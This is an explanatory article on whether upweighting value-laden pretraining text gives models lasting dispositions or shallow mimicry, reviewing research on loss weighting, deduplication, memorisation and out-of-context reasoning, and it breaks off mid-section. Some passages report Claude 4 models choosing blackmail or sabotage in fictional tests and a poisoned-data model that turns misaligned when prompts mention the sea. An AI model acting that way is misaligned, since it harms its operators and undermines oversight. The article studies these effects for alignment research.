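# Does upweighting value-laden text in pretraining produce lasting dispositions or shallow mimicry?

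## What is upweighting, and what would count as a lasting disposition?

Upweighting value-laden text means giving writing that shows, describes or argues for good or bad conduct more influence on a language model's training than its natural share of the data would give it. In practice, developers want more text about good conduct, such as stories in which an AI system refuses to deceive its operator or essays on why honesty matters. They add it before turning the model into an assistant, hoping that the model will come to act as the text describes. The model might instead just become good at producing such text. Telling these outcomes apart requires some knowledge of how training works and a clear idea of what to observe.

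### How a language model learns

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training text comes from a corpus, a very large collection of documents. At each position in the text, the training program computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. After each batch of text, the program uses the gradient of the loss to adjust the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The calculation is the same whether the text offers kind advice or makes a threat.

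Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training a language model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and reference works. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not yet behave like an assistant.

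Midtraining uses the same next-token objective as pretraining but a smaller, more selected body of text. For Olmo 3, this was 100 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics, code, question-and-answer text and the better web pages. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly comes from a mid-2024 OpenAI job description. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note that it has no standard definition and define it as any phase between pretraining and post-training. On their account, midtraining keeps some general text in the mix, whereas "continued pretraining" typically switches entirely to the new material.

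Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in several steps. In supervised finetuning, the model still learns to predict tokens, but from example conversations with good replies. Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same prompt and makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Post-training took about nine of the roughly 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues needed for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model.

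### Why developers care what the corpus says about AI

Pretraining corpora contain a lot of writing about AI systems, and much of it, from science fiction to research on AI risk, describes systems that lie, seek power or resist being shut down. In March, Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, proposed in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that learning to predict accounts of AI systems with bad goals makes a model more likely to adopt such goals. He worried that text in which AI systems deceive would strengthen the model's tendency to deceive, not that it would teach the model that deception exists, which any capable model will learn. He proposed filtering such text out and, according to the short history in *Alignment Pretraining Shows Promise*, "upweighting positive data".

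Anthropic arrived at a related view after its Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests where they acted through software tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this largely to the fact that nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, so in the unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what its pretraining text had led it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved markedly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If that explanation is right, changing the pretraining text changes what the model falls back on.

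Many people doubt that the effect is large. Turner called it still "pretty hypothetical" in an interview for Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks pretraining affects a model's alignment much less than post-training does. Raemon, a commenter on Turner's post, expected far more capable systems to rediscover the bad strategies on their own, however clean their training text, so that the bias would matter mainly for the first generations of barely superhuman AI. Another commenter pointed out that a model can pick up the idea of self-preservation from text unrelated to fictional computers. Researchers have since tested the hypothesis directly by pretraining otherwise similar models on different accounts of AI.

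### Three ways to raise a document's weight

Write $p_\theta(d)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to a document $d$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Training then seeks to lower

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{d} w(d)\,\bigl(-\log p_\theta(d)\bigr).$$

In plain pretraining, every weight $w(d)$ equals 1. To make a document count ten times as much, developers can put ten copies of it in the corpus, or keep one copy and multiply its loss by ten. They can also write nine new documents of the same kind. This raises the total weight of that kind, but each document keeps a weight of 1, and the sum now includes the new documents.

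*Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any rate of extra sampling, some set of loss weights gives exactly the same total loss. Copying and loss scaling would therefore produce the same model if each training step used the gradient over the whole corpus. Many researchers have treated the two methods as interchangeable, but real training estimates the gradient from small random batches, where they agree only on average. Loss scaling gives noisier estimates because a scarce document appears rarely but contributes a large gradient each time, whereas copying spreads that contribution over more appearances.

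Li and colleagues tested this on machine translation, with Romanian as the scarce language (600,000 sentence pairs, against 40 million or more for French or Czech). In the Czech and Romanian runs, the variance of the gradient's size between batches was 2.25 under loss scaling and 0.62 under extra sampling. The model also learned faster with extra sampling. At high sampling rates, though, it began to overfit Romanian, fitting its training sentences at the expense of new ones, before it had finished improving on the plentiful language. With enough steps, both methods reached about the same loss on unseen text. *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021) gives the same explanation for why extra sampling is steadier than loss scaling in classification. Neither work concerns values, but the argument about noise depends only on how lopsided the data is, and value-laden text is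 very scarce.

### A worked example

Suppose a corpus has 500 billion tokens, of which 50 million (0.01%) are value-laden, and the developers want to raise that share to about 1%. They can copy each value-laden passage 100 times, which brings the value-laden text to 5 billion tokens and the corpus to about 505 billion. They can instead multiply the loss on those passages by 100, or produce roughly 5 billion tokens of new value-laden text, which is about five million documents of a thousand tokens each.

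Now suppose that each batch holds 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so that the run takes about 240,000 steps. What the model meets along the way differs a good deal:

| Method | Value-laden sequences per batch | Weight of each | How often the same words return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss scaling | about one in every 20 batches | 100 | never |
| Copying | about five | 1 | every 2,400 steps or so |
| New documents | about five | 1 | never, or nearly |

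Li and colleagues calculate the noise of loss scaling by squaring each kind of text's target share, dividing by its natural share, and adding up the results. Assuming that all documents have gradients of similar size, the total here is 1.98, compared with 1 for copying. Half of the 1.98 comes from text that makes up one ten-thousandth of the corpus.

A hundred copies is also far more than developers normally allow. Ettinger and colleagues repeated the best 5% of their web text at most seven times, a limit they set by experiment. Under that limit, the 50 million tokens would become 350 million, a 0.07% share. A 1% share takes fewer copies in midtraining, because 1% of a 100-billion-token stage is only a billion tokens, or 20 copies. Even so, anyone who wants a 1% share without heavy repetition has to find new text or generate it with a language model. Documents generated this way are called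 synthetic documents.

Copies of one text will probably teach a model something different from new texts on the same theme. Suppose the corpus contains a story in which an AI bookkeeper called Tamsin finds an error in its own report and owns up before anyone notices. A model can lower its loss on a hundred copies of the story by memorizing the wording, including the name, the sum of money and the apology. A hundred different stories about owning up share none of those details, so memorizing one helps little with the others. Learning to predict that an AI in this position will own up helps with all of them.

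This argument is about what training makes easy, and it could fail in practice. If one language model writes all five million documents from a handful of prompts, the documents may share stock phrases and plots, and the trained model can lower its loss by learning those phrases and plots.

### What one would have to observe

Lasting dispositions and shallow mimicry can't be told apart by the training loss, because both lower it. The definitions therefore have to be based on the model's behaviour.

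Memorisation is the ability to reproduce particular training passages. For example, a model that has memorised the Tamsin story can complete it word for word from its first lines. Training on a passage can also have a weaker effect, in which the model gives the passage a higher probability than it would have without that training. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the official midtraining of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The control was the published model, which had seen the same data except for the insertions. For documents new to the model, a single exposure raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average (0.0221 in natural-log units), and the effect grew roughly in proportion to the number of copies, up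 to 32.

Research papers that Banaei and colleagues had *not* inserted also became more probable, by 0.042 per token. That is more than the 0.023 that an inserted paper gained over its held-out partner. Most of the inserted text was research papers, so the model had apparently become better at predicting the whole genre. Upweighting stories about honest AI systems should have the same side effect. The model would learn to predict other stories of that kind, beyond the exact passages it was trained on, but it would not necessarily act more honestly.

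Shallow mimicry means that a model acts on a value only when the prompt resembles the training text, or states the value without acting on it. Such a model can write a good new story about an honest bookkeeper and agree, when a user asks, that AI systems should admit mistakes. A disposition also guides what the model does under pressure and in situations unlike the training text. For example, a model accidentally deletes a column while using software tools to clean a customer database, and reports the deletion even though its instructions offer a reward for an error-free run. Calling this a disposition does not imply that the model has feelings or inner commitment. Dispositions also come in degrees, since a situation can be more or less unlike the training text and the pressure can be weak or strong.

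### Three tests, and why their results come apart

*Transfer* to situations unlike those in the added text is the most direct test. Researchers compare a model trained on that text with one that was not, using scenarios that differ from the text in topic, format and task. The results are hard to interpret without knowing how much the scenarios differ. Multiple-choice questions about the same dilemmas as the documents differ little. Open conversation on other subjects differs more, and agentic evaluations, in which the model takes a series of actions with tools, usually differ even more.

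The test for *survival* of later training uses the same two models. Researchers put both through identical post-training, or through further finetuning on harmless material such as mathematics, and then measure them again. They look at the gap between the two models because post-training alone tends to improve the conduct of both.

*Agreement between word and deed under pressure* is measured by comparing a model's stated values, or its predictions of its own behavior, with what it does when the good action means giving up something, such as the goal in its instructions or its own continued operation.

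A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Transfer depends on which features of a situation the model associates with the conduct, and survival depends on whether later training disturbs what the model learned. Agreement depends on whether learning to describe good conduct has also changed how the model chooses.

An effect of pretraining can easily survive later training without transferring to new settings. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the full official post-training, with supervised finetuning, preference optimisation and two rounds of reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average trace remained. But the trace was only a slight familiarity with some documents, which nobody would expect to change what the model does. An effect can also transfer without surviving, as when a model behaves well across many settings until a little finetuning on code erodes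 that behaviour.

Trained behavior can also transfer to situations similar to the training data but not to less similar ones. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on dilemmas much like those in their test, its misalignment rate on the test fell, but broader automated audits kept separate from training showed no such improvement. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a gap that appeared on questions close to the training documents but faded in chats and agentic tasks.

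Bad conduct can go undetected in the same way. In notes on an interview, Qureshi describes an experiment by the researcher Owain Evans in which a model was trained on harmful seafood recipes mixed with normal recipes. The model behaved well in general but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the prompt had nothing to do with food. A tester who never mentioned the sea would have missed the misalignment.

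Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model could memorise the constitution, Anthropic's long statement of how Claude should behave, without internalising it. Such a model could recite the document perfectly and ignore it when making decisions. To check for this, they compared scores on factual recall with scores on open-ended questions and on the blackmail test. The scores rose together across their experimental models, which counts against pure recitation. But the trained models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and this smaller inconsistency persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a production model.

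## What does a model learn from repeated text, and what from varied text?

Ordinary training text offers a parallel to the model that can recite a constitution and still ignore it. Licences, advertisements and syndicated news stories recur all over the web, and from 2021 onwards several groups measured what language models learn from the copies. They were concerned about privacy and wasted computing time rather than values, but copying a passage is one way to upweight it, and their experiments show the effect of the extra copies in some detail.

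### Removing the copies

When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, it deliberately showed the model its better sources more often than their share of the data. Developers then moved away from repetition. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that by then they normally trained for a single epoch (one pass over the data), and that nearly all the larger models either used deduplication or had too little documentation to tell whether they did.

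Much of the case for deduplication came from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), in which Lee, Ippolito and colleagues searched four standard datasets for copies. One of these, C4, holds 360 million web documents. Its makers had already removed repeated paragraphs, but it still contained one garbled 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times. Lee's group used one tool that deletes any run of 50 or more tokens that also occurs elsewhere, removing about 7% of C4's tokens. A second tool removes whole documents that closely match another document, even if some words differ, and it flagged about 3% of C4.

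They then trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the original C4 and one on each cleaned version, and had each model write 100,000 passages with no prompt. They counted a token as copied if it was part of a 50-token run that appears word for word in the training data.

| Training data | Copied tokens after one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
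| Exact repeated runs removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

The difference was clearer with prompts. Given the first 32 tokens of a training document that had duplicates, the model trained on the original data reproduced the continuation almost exactly more than 40% of the time.

The copies improved little else. All three models predicted unseen documents about equally well when the training data contained no near copies of them. The model trained on the original data did better only on unseen documents that had near copies in that data. On Wikipedia text, the model trained without exact repeats did better by almost three points of perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token), although it had seen less text. Whether deduplication improves general ability is less certain. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, scored models on 19 language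 tasks and found that deduplication did not help, though they note that it may reduce memorisation, which those tasks do not measure.

Many of the near-duplicates in C4 came from programs that filled templates with different names, places and dates. By that standard, changing only the name and the sum of money in the story of Tamsin the bookkeeper would produce a near-duplicate. Duplicates can also inflate test results. Lee and colleagues found that 4.6% of C4's held-out documents had a near copy in the training set. Transformer-XL, an earlier model trained on a news dataset, had a perplexity of 10.1 on held-out examples with near copies in its training set and 23.6 on the rest. An honesty test with scenarios from the same generator as the training stories could overstate a model's honesty in the same way.

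### How memorisation grows

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that language models generate a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. A model that matched the frequencies in its corpus would generate it only ten times as often. They measured how often models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters reproduced 100-character training passages, and the models almost never reproduced those that occurred once. Training for twice as many epochs roughly tripled the rate at every level of duplication, and a model trained on deduplicated text reproduced about a twentieth as much of its training data.

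Small, steady gains per token can produce this steep rise in recitation because they multiply across the tokens of a passage. Banaei and colleagues measured a gain of about 2% per token from a single exposure. A 100-character passage has perhaps 25 to 40 tokens. If each copy adds 0.022 to the log-probability of every token, nine extra copies multiply the probability of the whole passage by roughly 140 to 2,750. The models and corpora differ, so this is only a plausibility check.

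In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured the effects of three causes of memorisation. They gave a model the opening of a training passage, had it always pick the most probable next token, and checked whether its next 50 tokens matched the passage exactly. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text. Long and heavily copied passages were far more common in their sample than in the Pile, so the trends are more informative than the absolute percentages.

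The share of passages that a model could complete rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies. Models rarely completed passages with only a few copies, but the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6% of passages with 100 copies when given a 150-token prompt. Model size and prompt length had the same kind of effect. A model with ten times the parameters completed 19 percentage points more of the passages, and the largest model completed 33% from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt.

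To check whether larger models are just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had never trained on the Pile. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

The pattern was less consistent in other model families. T5 models, which learn to fill in gaps instead of continuing text, memorised about a tenth as much. A 66-billion-parameter OPT model memorised a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did. Its makers had deduplicated its training data, which also overlapped only partly with the Pile, and Carlini and colleagues could not separate the two effects. In the models that Lee's group trained, deduplication cut the completion rate from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies. It did not help for passages with more than about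 100 copies, probably because it had missed slightly altered copies.

Of these results, the effect of prompt length matters most for upweighting. A model may reproduce a memorised passage only when the prompt closely follows a long stretch of the original, which is a clear case of shallow mimicry. A short prompt can therefore fail to reveal memorisation, and a model that doesn't recite the Tamsin story on request may still have learned mainly its wording.

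### A small slice repeated many times

Repeated text might also harm the rest of the model. To measure this, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on 100 billion tokens each (*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, 2022). In a typical run, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small slice of the corpus, repeated to fill that share. The slice could be 1% of the total repeated 10 times, or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times.

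A model of 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data, or 100 million tokens, was repeated about 100 times, making up 10% of its training text. Its loss on unseen ordinary text rose nearly to the level of a model with 340 million parameters. Leaving out the repeated 10% would have done much less damage. Repeating a larger slice fewer times did less harm, and so did repeating a tiny slice very many times. The harmful range also depended on model size. With 1,220 repeats, performance dipped in models of 10 to 100 million parameters, and with 122 repeats it dipped at around a billion.

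Hernandez and colleagues offer an informal explanation. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of roughly 2.0 per token, and a model half that size has a loss of roughly 2.2. Text that a model has fully memorised has a loss of zero. If the larger model could memorise the repeated 10% by giving up half its effective size, its average training loss would be

$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98,$$

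which is slightly below 2.0. Training therefore favours the exchange. It happens only in the middle range because a large slice with few repeats is too hard to memorise, while a tiny one takes up so little of the model that the rest hardly suffers.

Memorising the copies reduces the average loss less when they make up a smaller share of the corpus. Suppose developers copy 50 million value-laden tokens 100 times, so that they make up 1% of the corpus. The same calculation gives an average loss of 0.99 × 2.2, or about 2.18, so using half the model to memorise the copies would no longer lower the average. Memorising them lowers it only if the loss on everything else rises by less than about 0.02. The runs with 1% repeated data were too noisy for the team to fit a curve. At 3%, the worst drop in general performance was equivalent to making the model about 15% smaller.

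Some abilities declined by much more than that average. An attention head is a component that lets a language model use earlier tokens. An induction head works with a second head to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If "Pot" was followed by "ter" earlier in a passage, "ter" becomes more likely after the next "Pot". This works even for names that weren't in the training data, so it is a small, fairly well-understood example of generalisation.

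To test copying, the team measured models' loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* pasted 11 times in a row, most of which a model can predict by looking back at earlier copies. With 3% repeated training data, some models did as badly as models a third of their size. The team also measured how well attention heads found the earlier match, and the average drop was equivalent to a 32% reduction in model size. One-layer models, which copy by a simpler route, also got worse. At the last three appearances of "Potters", the one-layer control model gave the correct ending a probability above 97%, while the one trained on repeated data gave it less than 4%.

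What happened inside the models is less clear. In one two-layer model, a head that matched fixed patterns seemed to have replaced the induction head. The team investigated whether the induction heads were weaker or other heads were interfering with them, but found no clear evidence of either.

They also took a model whose pretraining data had consisted of 90% repeats and finetuned it on Python code. It soon lost its fit to the repeated text, but the harm from memorising that text lasted longer. For several billion tokens, the model performed worse than one pretrained on unique text. This is discouraging for repeating text as a way to instil anything, though 90% is an extreme share. The repeated text was also sampled at random, and carefully selected writing might behave differently.

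### A whole corpus repeated a few times

Muennighoff and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion about repetition. To find out what developers should do when they run out of text, they trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on entire datasets repeated for up to 1,500 epochs. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion different tokens.

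To summarise the runs, they fitted a formula for how much fresh text a repeated dataset is worth:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens, and $R$ is the number of repetitions after the first pass, so four epochs give $R = 3$. The effective data $D'$ is the number of fresh tokens that would lower the loss as much as the repeated ones do. The constant $R^{*}$ sets how fast repeats lose their value.

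The formula assumes that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction, $1-\delta$, of the one before, so the total value of the passes is a geometric series, $U + (1-\delta)U + (1-\delta)^2U + \cdots$. Setting $R^{*} = (1-\delta)/\delta$ and approximating $(1-\delta)^R$ as $e^{-R/R^{*}}$ gives the formula. Fitting it to 182 training runs gave $R^{*} = 15.39$, which means each repetition is worth about 6% less than the one before.

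| Passes over the data | Repetitions $R$ | Tokens processed | Effective data $D'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 $U$ | 1 $U$ |
| 4 | 3 | 4 $U$ | 3.73 $U$ |
| 7 | 6 | 7 $U$ | 5.97 $U$ |
| 16 | 15 | 16 $U$ | 10.58 $U$ |
| 101 | 100 | 101 $U$ | 16.37 $U$ |

Four passes over the same text deliver 93% of the value of an equal amount of fresh text. The data-related part of the loss scales roughly as the effective data $D'$ to the power of −0.35, so the missing 7% raises it by only about 2.5%. With 100 repetitions, the effective data has almost reached its ceiling of 16.39 $U$, and further passes add almost nothing. If the formula applied to the 50 million value-laden tokens copied 100 times, the model would process 5 billion tokens and get the value of about 820 million fresh ones.

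The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues allows for repeated text that stops helping the model, but it can't represent repetition that harms it. They acknowledge this and left some runs out of the fit because of it. In runs with 44 epochs, the loss began to rise partway through training, and the formula badly underestimated the final loss.

### Why the verdicts differ

The obvious difference is the number of repeats, four against a hundred, but the interval between repeats also differs. A passage repeated after 44 billion tokens in the four-epoch run, but after only a billion in the worst case for the 800-million-parameter model.

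A model can memorise repeated text only if it has enough capacity to store it. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), part 3.3 of a series of controlled experiments, estimates that a language model can store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At a loss of 2.0, each token carries about 2.9 bits that the model cannot predict and would have to store to memorise the text. Memorising the slice of 100 million tokens would then take about 290 million bits, or 18% of what an 800-million-parameter model can hold. Memorising the 44 billion tokens of the four-epoch run would take about seven times the capacity of the 8.7-billion-parameter model. That model can't reach a low loss by memorising the text, so it has to learn patterns that many passages share.

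By the same measure, 50 million value-laden tokens would take up about 1% of a model with 7 billion parameters. This estimate is rough because the 2-bit figure comes from simple facts, not running prose. But it suggests that a large model could memorise a small collection of value-laden text with little effect on its other abilities. Repeating the text many times might then do no visible harm and still teach the model mostly its wording.

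More recent work partly reconciles the two verdicts. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compares the loss after several epochs with the loss expected from the same amount of fresh text. The gap grows faster than the number of repeats, and more steeply for larger models and smaller sets of unique text. In its proposed law, the model keeps learning something from repeated tokens, but repetition also adds an overfitting penalty that depends on the model's size relative to the unique data. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) makes a similar argument from the theory of linear regression.

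The penalty for repetition is probably not fixed. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that regularisation, a family of methods that limit overfitting, could prevent the rise in loss, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) combines improved regularisation with new scaling laws. Four epochs still seems a sensible limit for a large corpus. In the 2023 formula, the benefit of repetition levels off, which seems to understate the harm of repeating a small slice many times. For a small slice, the limit of seven copies that Ettinger and colleagues set for Olmo 3's best web pages seems safer than a hundred copies.

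### Facts in one wording and in many

A low loss on a passage does not show whether the model can use the information in it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this in part 3.1 of the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, with 100,000 invented people. Each person had a six-sentence biography giving their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and city of work. Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained small models from scratch on the biographies, then finetuned them on questions and answers about half of the people. They tested the models on questions about the other half, who had appeared only in the biographies.

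With one fixed biography per person, the models learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy, but they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Most of their correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. Allen-Zhu and Li got no better results from a larger model that saw each biography 1,350 times, or from any of the finetuning settings they tried. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, the models answered 96.6% of the questions correctly.

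Among the partial versions, five rewordings with the sentences always in the same order gave 41%, while five random orders of the same six sentences, with no rewording, gave 70%. In this experiment, reordering the facts helped more than rephrasing them.

To see why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. In models trained on single biographies, a classifier did little better than chance at naming the employer until just before the employer appeared, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had tied the employer to all the text before it, including the birth date, city, university and subject. In models trained on varied biographies, the classifier could read all six facts right after the person's name. A question supplies only the name, so the models trained on single biographies can't answer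 it, while those trained on varied biographies can.

When only some of the people had varied biographies, answers about the others also improved, as if the model had learned a general way of linking facts to names. A model trained on one biography per person reached 86.6% accuracy when the questions and answers about half of the people were included in pretraining rather than in a later stage. So varying the text and including examples of its use during pretraining can each make stored text usable.

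Similarly, a model trained on identical copies of the Tamsin story could learn to associate the confession with the exact words before it, rather than with the situation of an AI that has found its own mistake.

### From descriptions to actions

Answering a question about a fact is very different from behaving as a text describes. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing the second. They studied "out-of-context" reasoning (a term from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023), in which a model uses something it learned in training that isn't in the prompt. They invented seven chatbots and finetuned the largest GPT-3 base model on descriptions of them, for example that Pangolin answers in German and that Aardvark answers with a country's calling code. The training data included no examples of the chatbots' replies. The team then prompted the model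 to reply as each chatbot.

After training on 300 identical copies of each description, the model did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% for an untrained model, a difference the team attributes to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, the rate was 17%. Without paraphrases, adding examples of three other chatbots doing their own tasks did not help. Paraphrasing was therefore necessary and sufficient in this setup, although 17% is a low rate for an instruction as simple as "answer in German".

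The models learned to describe a chatbot's task much more easily than to carry it out. Even the smallest models could state the task in response to new prompts, but their ability to do it improved mainly with model size. When the prompt named only the company behind the chatbot, so that the model had to connect two documents, the best score was 9%. The team also noticed that finetuning a model on a sentence of the form "A was the mayor of B" does not make it more likely to produce A when asked for the mayor of B. This is another case in which the model learned the order of the words along with the fact.

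In a second experiment, two fictitious news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of each of 60 chatbots. For 40 of them, the training data also included an unattributed description that agreed with one of the two outlets. If at least 75% of these unattributed descriptions agreed with the more reliable outlet, the model repeated that outlet's description at least 92% of the time when asked about the other 20 chatbots. This tested only recall. When the team tried to get the model to act on the more reliable outlet's description, the early results were inconclusive. Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied a closely related setting.

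In the last experiment, the team finetuned LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions and then used reinforcement learning to train it to write film reviews in response to an English prompt. The reward was up to 1 point for a positive tone and 10 points for writing in German, though the prompt never mentioned German. After 500 steps, models finetuned on descriptions of the German-speaking chatbot Pangolin answered in German 88% of the time. Control models, which had the same training data without the Pangolin descriptions, never earned the larger reward. Once a model had learned to answer in German, it tended to do so even when the prompt named a different chatbot.

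This suggests that added text could matter a great deal even if its direct effect is weak. A description may make a model just likely enough to produce a behaviour during later training for that training to strengthen it, after which the behaviour no longer depends on the description. The same mechanism would work for bad behaviour.

The model could already do all of these tasks. For example, it could write German before it was trained on descriptions of Pangolin. The training sets were also small and artificial, and the descriptions were added during finetuning. Berglund and colleagues point out that a large pretraining corpus could make such reasoning harder, because the model has more to search through, or easier, because it has more knowledge to connect to a description.

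### The step from facts to values

These experiments measured loss, verbatim recall, answers about invented people, and performance on toy tasks. None of them trained a model on a value or gave it a moral choice, so any conclusion about honesty or restraint is an inference. The effects of repetition and variety on such values could be stronger or weaker than these results suggest.

Values may need less variety than facts do. An invented person's birth city is arbitrary, so no other text helps to predict it. Honesty already appears throughout the corpus, in fiction, advice and reporting, and any base model can portray an honest character. Upweighted text would only have to change which familiar kind of conduct the model draws on when it plays an AI assistant. But in the closest case above, Pangolin, the model also knew German beforehand, and repeated copies still failed.

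Values may also need more variety than facts do. Five biographies of one person all include the same employer, so the fact they share is clear. A thousand stories about owning up might have in common honesty in general, honesty about money, or merely an AI apologising near the end. Deduplication tools can count shared words, but no measure in these studies shows which of these patterns a model has learned. Finding out depends on the make-up of the documents and on tests that differ from them.

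These studies also didn't test a described behaviour against a reward for doing something else. A question about a birth city has one right answer, and nothing encourages the model to give a different one. In the film-review experiment, the reward favoured the described behaviour. An AI system that has to choose between admitting an error and finishing its task faces a conflict between the two.

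## What happens when pretraining text is weighted or tagged by its values?

Honesty under pressure is hard to score automatically, so early experiments on values in pretraining used behavior that shows in a single sentence. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models on the same text with six different objectives and compared what the models wrote. One objective is literal upweighting, in which the weight on each sentence's loss depends on how good the sentence is.

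### A score for every sentence

The experiment's three tasks were to avoid toxic text, such as insults and threats; to avoid giving out personal data, such as names and email addresses; and to write Python code that follows PEP 8, the language's style guide. Only the first is much like a value, and the third is largely about layout.

The team split each training document $x$ into segments $x^1, \ldots, x^n$, which are sentences or lines of code. An automatic scorer then gave each segment a reward $R(x^i)$. For toxicity, the reward is minus the probability that the segment is toxic, as estimated by the Detoxify classifier. For the other tasks, it is minus the number of personal details or style violations per character, so the best possible reward for every task is zero.

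Every model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. To test a model, the team had it write 4,096 short texts and ran the same scorer on them. The misalignment score is the average result with its sign reversed, so lower is better. This test is very close to the training signal, so a good score shows that the model avoids what the scorer detects but gives little evidence about its other behavior.

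### The six objectives

Training maximises each of the following quantities, summed over all documents. Plain pretraining uses the log-probability of the text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plain}}(x) = \sum_{i} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

Here $x^{<i}$ stands for all the segments before segment $i$.

*Filtering* drops any document whose average reward is at or below a threshold $t$. The team repeated the remaining documents for several epochs to keep the number of training tokens fixed.

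$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}}(x) = \begin{cases} \log p_\theta(x) & \text{if } \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R(x^i) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Conditional training* keeps everything and puts a tag $c^i$ in front of each segment. The tag is "good" if the reward reaches the threshold and "bad" if it does not. The model learns to predict the tags along with the text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x) = \log p_\theta(c^1, x^1, \ldots, c^n, x^n)$$

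When the team later used the model, they supplied the good tag at the start and set the probability of the bad tag to zero.

*Unlikelihood training* imitates the good segments and pushes down the probability of each token $x^i_j$ in the bad ones, with a coefficient $\alpha$ for the strength of the push:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x) = \sum_{i:\,R(x^i) > t} \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) + \alpha \sum_{i:\,R(x^i) \le t} \sum_j \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(x^i_j \mid \text{earlier tokens})\bigr)$$

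*Reward-weighted regression* multiplies the log-probability of each segment by a weight that grows with its reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x) = \sum_i \log p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})\, e^{R(x^i)/\beta}$$

The weights are very unequal when $\beta$ is small and become nearly equal as it grows. Since no reward is above zero, no weight exceeds 1, so good text gains influence only relative to bad text, which gets lower weights.

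*Advantage-weighted regression* bases the weight on how much better a segment is than expected. The model has an extra output $V$ that predicts the reward at each token, and the advantage is $A(x^i_j) = R(x^i) - V(x^i_j)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}(x) = \alpha \sum_{i,j} \log p_\theta(x^i_j \mid \text{earlier tokens})\, e^{A(x^i_j)/\beta} - (1-\alpha) \sum_{i,j} \bigl[V(x^i_j) - R(x^i)\bigr]^2$$

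### One good sentence and one bad one

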